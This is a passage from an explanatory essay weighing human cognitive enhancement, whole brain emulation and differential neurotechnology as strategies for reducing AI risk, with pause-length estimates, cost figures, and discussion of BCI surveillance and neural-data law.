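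On a quick schedule, the method would be ready at the end of 2031 and the first children would be born in 2032. They would start work at 20 and solve alignment ten years later, in 2062. This is very optimistic, since forecasters don't expect even an ordinary baby from stem-cell eggs or sperm until 2033. A slower schedule starts with births in 2039, the earlier estimate for iterated embryo selection. If those children finished PhDs at 27 and then needed 20 years to solve alignment, they would solve it in 2086.

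The table shows how long a pause would have to last if AI research stopped just before AGI.

| When AGI would arrive without a pause | Quick schedule | Slower schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 32 years | 56 years |
| 2039 | 23 years | 47 years |
| 2050 | 12 years | 36 years |
| 2065 | none | 21 years |

Even the slower schedule might be too quick. One commenter on the same essay expected regulators to let a lightly modified generation grow up before allowing larger changes, and guessed the whole process would take about 50 years. The first group might also be too small, because Yudkowsky and Soares want many enhanced researchers.

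An adult treatment would greatly shorten the pause. If volunteers became much more capable in 2039 and solved alignment within ten years, the pause would need to last only 19 years even if AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030. But Benson-Tilsen doubts that adult methods would arrive sooner without an enormous research programme. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from people already alive, while researchers trying to improve an adult brain would have to test each method and perhaps wait a year for results. Animal experiments wouldn't help much beyond safety testing, because nobody has a measure of animal intelligence that carries over well to people.

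The length of the pause matters because keeping AGI banned is itself a state risk. If the chance of someone breaking the ban and building AGI were 2 percent each year, it would be about 22 percent over 12 years, 48 percent over 32 and 68 percent over 56. The yearly risk might also rise, because governments can detect huge data centres more easily than Blue research on ordinary computers. A long pause could therefore fail before the enhanced researchers had finished.

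Benson-Tilsen argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AGI will probably arrive first. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50 is then

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

If research today let enhanced people remove the danger in year 40 instead of year 50, it would prevent a catastrophe in about 5 percent of cases. With a 10 percent yearly chance of AGI, it would do so in about 1 percent.

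This calculation assumes that AGI would otherwise be certain to cause catastrophe and that the enhanced people would be certain to succeed. If each had a 50 percent chance, the first figure would fall to about 1.3 percent. That would still be a large benefit for a modest research programme, but bringing enhancement forward by ten years would be a remarkable achievement, and a small programme would probably manage much less.

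### Whether enhanced people would make AI safer

Enhanced people might build AGI instead of making it safe. AI companies offer high salaries and interesting technical problems, and already recruit many very able people. Benson-Tilsen replies that smarter researchers would understand the danger better, and that it would be harder to keep building AGI if most of the obviously smartest people opposed it. But in 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all signed a statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction, and all three continued to lead companies trying to build AGI.

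One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on AI risk. Benson-Tilsen answers that useful work on the problem takes high ability combined with other rare traits, such as good strategic judgement. A larger number of highly able people would therefore include more people with the whole combination.

Enhancing people would increase the number working on safety, but it wouldn't necessarily improve their odds of success. Suppose that one in 10,000 highly able people works on alignment and one in 100 builds AI. Doubling the number of able people doubles both groups, so the builders still outnumber the alignment researchers by 100 to one. To improve the odds, enhancement would have to produce people who could solve problems that no number of today's researchers could. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people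 just beyond the level of the best scientists in history could do this, but nobody can test that belief yet.

A related objection is that making people more intelligent wouldn't necessarily make them wiser. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. People who became more inventive without becoming more careful could be similarly dangerous. He replies that judgement is partly a thinking skill, and that if enough people were enhanced, some would also happen to be wise. But a few wise people might not be able to restrain the others.

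A commenter on *New cause area* suggested offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted a moral enhancement, such as greater empathy. Nobody knows how to enhance people morally, and whoever defined moral improvement would have a lot of power. Researchers would also struggle to select for wisdom, because no test measures it as well as IQ tests measure reasoning.

### Fairness and consent

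If only rich families could afford strong enhancement, their children could have large advantages in education and work, and might pass these on. Commenters on Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* worried that other parents would feel obliged to pay for enhancement, or would have fewer children because they couldn't afford it. Benson-Tilsen thinks the procedure could become fairly cheap once researchers had developed it, and he wants it to be available to everyone. He thinks restricting it to a chosen group would be impractical and morally fraught.

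His position conflicts with part of the halt-and-enhance plan. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses, and recognise that it might seize power. They would guard against this by starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing intelligence slowly and designing the team's institution carefully. But a genetic programme can't choose babies for their altruism. Open access would avoid creating a small elite, but would also enhance people who went on to build AI. If access were restricted, someone would have the power to decide who became a genius.

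Children couldn't consent to having their genes selected or edited, but no child consents to its genes or upbringing, so lack of consent alone can't rule out every choice that parents make. The force of this objection also depends partly on the method. A child chosen by embryo selection would otherwise never have existed, so it is hard to say that the selection harmed the child. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. An edited embryo, by contrast, could have grown up without the edit, so the resulting person could reasonably complain about the edit's side effects.

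Those side effects might take decades to appear. A commenter on the *FAQ* warned that small genetic effects found in ordinary people might not simply add up when hundreds are combined, and the first strongly enhanced children would be the first test of whether they do. These children would also grow up knowing that adults had created them partly to solve a particular problem. Greater ability might give them more choices, but pressure to work on alignment would take some away. The plan would have to let them refuse, so it would need more enhanced children than the number of researchers it aimed to produce.

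The same commenter compared the project to eugenics, which also promised more than its science could deliver and appealed to people's prejudices. Benson-Tilsen answers that eugenicists wanted an authority to decide which traits were good, whereas he wants parents to decide for their own families. This distinction matters, but a government that believed human survival depended on producing a thousand geniuses might not leave the decision to parents.

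### The cost of waiting

A safe superintelligence might cure diseases that now kill millions of people, so a long pause could lead to many more deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Over 32 years, that is about 1.9 billion deaths, or 23 percent of today's population of about 8.2 billion.

Suppose AGI would prevent all of these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A 32-year pause would then be worthwhile, counting only people alive today, if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than about 23 percentage points. If AGI would prevent only half the deaths, the pause would need to lower that chance by about 12 points. These estimates are rough because some of those who died would have been born during the pause.

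Bostrom distinguishes this person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of existing people, from an impersonal one that also values creating new people if their lives are worth living. Extinction would prevent all future lives, so on the impersonal view even a small reduction in its probability could justify decades of delay. People who agree about the risks of AI could therefore disagree about a pause because they value future people differently.

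Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that medical research would continue during a halt, with help from AI built for narrow biological tasks. They also suggest preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine could revive them. Narrow AI and new treatments would reduce the harm from waiting. Brain preservation is far more speculative, because nobody has revived a preserved human brain.

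### Building AGI first

The opposite plan is to build a safe AGI and then use it to develop enhancement. A commenter on *New cause area* preferred this order because a superintelligence could do the work faster and more safely than people. Shulman thinks an advanced AGI could quickly develop whole brain emulation, which would probably be more powerful than any implant. This plan would also avoid a 20-year wait for children to grow up.

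Building AGI first works only if that AGI is safe, and opponents of this order doubt that people can make it safe. *Biological superintelligence* makes the boldest case for enhancing people first, arguing that superintelligence based on the human brain would avoid the alignment problem altogether. That goes too far, because enhanced people could still be cruel, mistaken or hungry for power. But their motives would at least be familiar, and modest enhancement probably wouldn't change those motives beyond recognition.

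Supporters of building AGI first could make an AI just capable enough to help with alignment, then use it to make later systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem beyond the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check its answer. A government would have similar difficulty checking the work of enhanced researchers far cleverer than its own advisers. It would have to trust them, and the case for enhancement rests partly on the belief that people deserve that trust more than machines do.

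Checking an answer may be much easier than finding it. People can often verify a mathematical proof they could never have discovered. If alignment is similar, moderately capable AI could help a great deal with it under human supervision. But an alignment method could pass every available test and still fail in a system far more capable than any tested before.

The two orders, enhancement first and AGI first, overlap if people use AI to speed up enhancement and stop developing AI before it becomes dangerous. Stopping later would give enhancement researchers better tools, but anyone who broke the ban would have less work left to build AGI.

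## Choosing which brain technologies to speed up

People who want emulation or enhancement to come before AGI need to choose which brain research to fund, because some of it might help AI developers most. Bostrom raised this problem about whole brain emulation.

### Bostrom's coupling argument

Two technologies are coupled if developing one tends to lead to the other. Bostrom thinks emulation is coupled to neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. An emulation needs a full scan of a person's brain and an accurate model of how each type of neuron behaves. Researchers might discover how the cortex learns well before they have either, and a company could build that method into an AI. A project meant to create a digital person would then have helped create an AI with no particular reason to share human values.

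Eth explains that Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the least safe kind. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, so people would find it harder to give it the goals they wanted. It would also lack the compassion that an emulation might inherit from the person whose brain was scanned. So even if emulation is the safest path, funding it could be a mistake if the money mostly brought neuromorphic AI closer.

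According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also doubts the advantages of emulation itself. One is that people already know how human minds perform, but they would know much less about a modified emulation, and engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand. Another is that emulations would have human values. Bostrom replies that a copy good enough to do paid work might not be accurate enough to preserve the person's values, and that people often behave badly anyway.

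The last supposed advantage is a slower takeoff (the rise from human-level to far greater intelligence), which would give people more time to react. Bostrom isn't sure the takeoff would be slower. A slower one would also make several competing powers more likely to emerge instead of a single dominant one, and he thinks that outcome would probably be worse.

Emulation would also leave the danger from AI in place, because somebody would probably later build an AI more powerful than any emulation. Humanity would then have to survive two transitions instead of one. Suppose that the move to emulation carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and that building AI without emulations carries a 30 percent risk. Starting with emulation is then safer only if emulations can cut the risk from AI to below about 22 percent.

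Bostrom sees some reasons to think that developing brain emulations first could make the transition to AI safer. A new AI would have less of an advantage over fast, numerous emulations than over ordinary people, and the group that led in emulation might have a long enough lead to develop AI carefully. But he is unsure of the overall effect of going through both transitions.

### Eth's case for emulation first

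Eth agrees that neuromorphic AI is the most dangerous kind but thinks emulation should come first. He plots safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. The curve starts at moderate safety for AI designed from scratch, falls as designs borrow more from the brain and get messier, and reaches its lowest point at neuromorphic AI. It then rises steeply, because a very close copy of a person would have that person's values.

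Eth accepts that the later move from emulation to AI would be the bigger risk. But he expects society to upload unusually able and ethical people, the kind he would want working on safe AI. With enough hardware, they could think much faster than anyone alive. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate of about 1,000 times human speed. They could also give an AI far more feedback about human values in the time available. If they couldn't make AI safe, Eth argues, ordinary people would be even less likely to.

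Hanson's own picture of a world of emulations is less reassuring, because employers would copy whichever emulations were most profitable, and those might not be the most ethical. Eth acknowledges this and also concedes that fierce competition might lead firms to skip safety measures.

Eth proposes developing nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to measure what happens inside and between living neurons. He doubts that emulation is possible without them, because much of the brain's processing happens within cells, and an electron microscope shows only the structure of dead tissue. Neuromorphic AI depends less on the probes, because its designers only have to find some general principles and can fill the gaps with their own algorithms.

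Probes would still help neuromorphic AI somewhat, and might let it arrive before AI designed from scratch. Eth answers that a gain of a few years is most likely to change which technology comes first when the two would otherwise arrive close together. He expects neuromorphic AI and emulation to arrive at about the same time because they depend on much of the same research. AI designed from scratch depends on different research and could arrive much earlier or much later, so the same gain is less likely to change whether neuromorphic AI arrives before it.

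An example with invented dates shows how this works. Neuromorphic AI would arrive in 2070. Emulation could arrive at any time between 2068 and 2078, and AI designed from scratch at any time between 2030 and 2110, with all dates in each range equally likely. Probes would bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six.

| What arrives first | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
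| AI designed from scratch | 50% | 45% |
| Neuromorphic AI | 40% | 27% |
| Emulation | 10% | 28% |

The probes speed up neuromorphic AI but make it less likely to come first, as long as emulation is close behind. If emulation would otherwise arrive 5 to 15 years after neuromorphic AI, the same probes wouldn't let emulation catch up, and the chance of neuromorphic AI coming first would rise from 50 to 54 percent.

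*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives reasons to expect a long gap between partial results that an AI company could use and a complete emulation. A complete emulation has to get everything right, including slow changes inside neurons that affect learning over hours or days. The essay concludes that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem would do harm. Researchers could use machine learning to fill in the parts of the brain they didn't understand, but this would make the emulation more capable without making it more human, which would weaken the reason for thinking it safe.

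### Mapping the circuits behind human motives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, also expects brain-like AI to come before emulation, but he supports one part of emulation research, mapping the brain's wiring. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he separates the parts of the brain that learn, such as the cortex, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks produce innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion. If researchers worked out how the brain learns before they understood these drives, companies could build a powerful AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

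Byrnes thinks maps would help more with the drives. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, much as a trained network's weights do, and reveals little about how it learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small, specialized circuits, so their wiring should reveal more about what they do. In a comment under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, someone who appears to be Byrnes says there are a few thousand relevant groups of neurons, and that scientists carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years, but a map could show which ones to study first.

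Marblestone and Payne make a similar proposal in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They note that existing maps of mammal brains leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociability. They worry that training a language model on people's ratings leaves its internal drives unchanged, and hope that studying the brain's reward circuits would lead to better training goals.

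This hope is plausible, but a wiring diagram of compassion wouldn't show how to build a compassionate AI. People's drives develop in a body and over a childhood, and the same drives produce cruelty as well as kindness. The essay's author also objects, in the discussion, that research that is safe to publish because it avoids the core of how intelligence works probably can't solve the hardest parts of alignment, such as keeping an AI's goals stable as it becomes more intelligent.

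Maps might also shorten the gap between brain-like AI and emulation, as Eth wanted. If scientists already had a complete map of a human brain when somebody discovered how brains learn, emulation might follow brain-like AI quickly. Byrnes lists several reasons why emulation could still take years, including memories that depend on something other than wiring.

### Now that other kinds of AI are far ahead

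Today's leading AI models draw little on recent neuroscience, so AI designed from scratch may arrive before either neuromorphic AI or emulation. In the invented example, if AI designed from scratch were certain to arrive by 2060, neither of the other two could come first, with or without probes.

Max Schons, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, estimates that the first human brain emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo that quotes him, predicts that AGI will come sooner. It estimates that even with a superintelligence's help, emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because neurons in a dish need months to mature and researchers would want to test the method on a mouse before destroying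 a human brain to scan it.

The memo's cost estimates also weaken Eth's argument that emulations would handle the second transition well. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour to rent. The emulation would run at most about five times as fast as a person, not 1,000 times. An hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a well-paid professional's. Some estimates of how much computing the brain does are far lower, so cheaper emulations may be possible, but nobody knows whether they would still think like the original person.

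Small errors could matter too. Common drugs and minor genetic differences can change someone's mood or personality, so a slightly wrong model of how synapses change might produce a person who was "effectively drunk or insane".

Eth's curve also fits current AI badly. He and Bostrom expected AI designed from scratch to be fairly orderly, but today's models are trained networks that their developers only partly understand. These models are messy without being much like a brain, and they have learned a great deal about human values from text, so similarity to the brain is a poor guide to how safe they are.

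The coupling argument would matter again if current methods stalled, as Byrnes in 2023 expected language models to do. A learning rule from the brain might then restart progress, and companies could add it to their existing systems. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a company called Flourish has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

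Emulation could also become important if governments halted AI development. The memo considers this the best case for investing in emulation, but finds the benefit small. Let h be the monthly risk that the halt collapses, T the number of months needed to build emulations, and Δ the number of months that early investment saves. The investment makes the difference only if the halt would have collapsed during the time saved. The chance of this is highest when h = 1/T, and is then about

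Δ / (e · T)

where e is about 2.72. The memo estimates that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives a chance of 0.9 percent at best. It also guesses that there is only a 1 percent chance of a world in which such a halt happens and emulations are useful. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 11,000.

These inputs are guesses, and the 12-month figure assumes that people already have AGI to do the research. If they stopped AI development before building AGI, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, emulation would probably take decades. Early investment could then save much more time, but the halt would have to last much longer.

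### Favouring some tools over others

Some advocates apply Bostrom's idea of differential development to neurotechnology in general. Wen (2024) defines neurotechnology as any tool that directly observes or affects the nervous system, so the term covers antidepressants and brain scanners as well as BCIs. Differential neurotechnology development means building the most beneficial or protective of these tools before the others.

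Its advocates are especially interested in better ways of reading the brain, such as ultrasound imaging. Researchers could use them to study moral judgement with only a few volunteers, and read-only devices are safer from a hostile AI. Advocates also favour tools that would improve people's reasoning. They worry more about devices that act on pleasure and motivation, which could be addictive or change people's values, and about research that would give AI developers a better learning algorithm.

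They mostly propose funding the good tools rather than banning the bad ones. Eth argues that an extra person makes more difference working on safeguards, because far more people already work on the risky technologies. Eth adds that calls to slow research can provoke a backlash, and that if only cautious researchers listen, less cautious ones will take over the work.

Funders may have more influence over brain devices than over AI software, because one company's patents can block a whole type of device. A shared pool of patents could keep useful tools available to everyone. Funders could also recruit healthy volunteers for trials, since companies developing medical devices have little reason to do so.

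In May 2024 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, gathered about 60 researchers, founders and funders to compare the options. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, gives their rough estimates:

| Approach | Cost | Time | A risk they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation of a human brain | $2–4 billion | 10 years | It arrives after AGI |
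| Emulation learned from recordings and behaviour | $1–2 billion | 7 years | People misuse the data |
| BCIs that enhance people | over $1 billion | over 5 years | Enhanced people build unsafe AI faster |
| AI modelled on human social behaviour | $1 million | 3 years | It understands feelings without sharing them |

These numbers look optimistic. Neuralink has raised more than $1 billion over ten years without enhancing anyone's thinking. One of the workshop's groups thought that learning a human emulation from recordings might take 20 years, not seven. The low cost estimate for socially minded AI covers simulated agents and a test of how they treat one another, which are far from a safe AGI.

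### Brain research as a tool for AI safety

Patrick Mineault, who spoke at the workshop, and his colleagues examined such ideas in more detail in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. One proposal is to study why people's senses are hard to fool. Changing a few pixels can make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another, while a person sees no difference. In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues put a simulation of the first stage of the visual cortex in front of standard networks, which made them harder to fool. This is evidence that copying the brain can improve reliability, though recognising pictures correctly is only a small part of safety.

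They also suggest working out which goals the brain's learning serves, much as Byrnes does, and building "digital twins", AI models that predict how a particular brain would respond. Mineault said at the workshop that a million hours of neural recordings would be comparable to a trillion tokens of text, and might be nearly enough to train a broad model of this kind. Scientists could then run experiments on the model that they couldn't run on an animal. But these uses would have to work better than cheaper methods, and brain-tuning speech models didn't.

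A different proposal is to use brain scans to check whether leaders are honest about a treaty. If several countries agreed not to build superintelligence, each might fear that another was cheating, and a reliable lie detector could reassure them. A chip company could likewise use brain scans to test customers' intentions and sell only to those who passed.

Current lie detection methods are nowhere near good enough. In 2011, Ganis and colleagues used fMRI to identify lies with 100 percent accuracy in a simple laboratory task, but accuracy fell to 33 percent when participants made tiny finger and toe movements to disrupt the scan. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 officials were lying and the test was right 90 percent of the time, it would catch 9 liars and wrongly flag 99 honest people.

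A leader could also pass a brain scan honestly because subordinates had hidden a secret project, or pass it and change their mind the next day. Inspectors who count chips and measure a data centre's power use would probably be more useful, because they don't have to trust anybody's intentions. A scan could be voluntary in principle, but refusing one would look like an admission of guilt.

### Surveillance, coercion and altered motives

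EA Forum's *Brain-computer interfaces* cites a 2020 essay in which Jack Rafferty claimed that BCIs could make lasting totalitarian rule significantly more likely. Dictators have trouble knowing who is loyal, because opponents hide their views until they think enough others will join them. Suppose a coup needs ten conspirators and the police have a 20 percent chance of detecting each one. All ten would stay hidden about 11 percent of the time. If brain monitoring raised the chance of detecting each one to 50 percent, all ten would stay hidden only about 0.1 percent of the time.

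A device that could change people's motives would be even more dangerous, because it might remove their wish to resist. A regime that could do this to its own officials might never face a coup.

This threat is far off. Nearly everyone would need a device that could detect political attitudes, whereas today's implants mostly detect intended movements. In 2023, Tang and colleagues reconstructed the gist of stories people heard in an fMRI scanner, but only after training a decoder on many hours of scans from each cooperating participant. Participants could defeat the decoder by thinking about something else. Governments can already learn a lot about people's opinions from phones and cameras, without making anyone wear a device. But even an inaccurate device could scare people out of dissenting if they believed it worked.

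Milder coercion could come much sooner. An employer might require workers to wear an attention-tracking headband like the one tested in Chinese schools, and those who needed the job would have little choice. The data might affect who got promoted even if it were unreliable.

Stimulation from medical implants can alter motives unintentionally. In 2004, Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator relieved his symptoms but made him manic. With the device off, he was bedridden but could think clearly. The doctors asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors could not consult a patient's earlier self this way if a device had changed his values gradually and permanently.

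### Rules on brain devices and neural data

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology on 12 November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that the standard covers products from design to disposal and addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments. The standard isn't legally binding.

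UNESCO's global standard on neurotechnology contains more than 100 recommendations, some about speculative practices such as advertising to people in their dreams (Health Tech World, *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’*, 2025). The standard treats neural data as a new category that needs protection. The Canada, Germany and UK National Commissions for UNESCO (2026) say it also covers other information that could reveal someone's mental state, and they name surveillance, coercion and military use among the risks.

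Binding laws are narrower. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's brain data. By the end of 2025, four American states (Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut) had added neural data to their privacy laws.

Colorado's law protects neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California's law lets people limit how companies use data measured from their nervous system, but doesn't count information inferred from other sources as neural data. Under that law, a company that guessed a user's mood from an EEG headband would be handling neural data, but one that guessed it from typing speed wouldn't.

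The European Union's general privacy law gives extra protection to health data, which would include many brain recordings, but it doesn't mention neural data. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban probably rules out some uses of attention-tracking headbands, but a company could argue that attention isn't an emotion.

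The American state laws mainly restrict businesses, so they would do little to stop the government surveillance that Rafferty fears. Constitutional protection like Chile's can also restrict governments, but few countries have adopted it.
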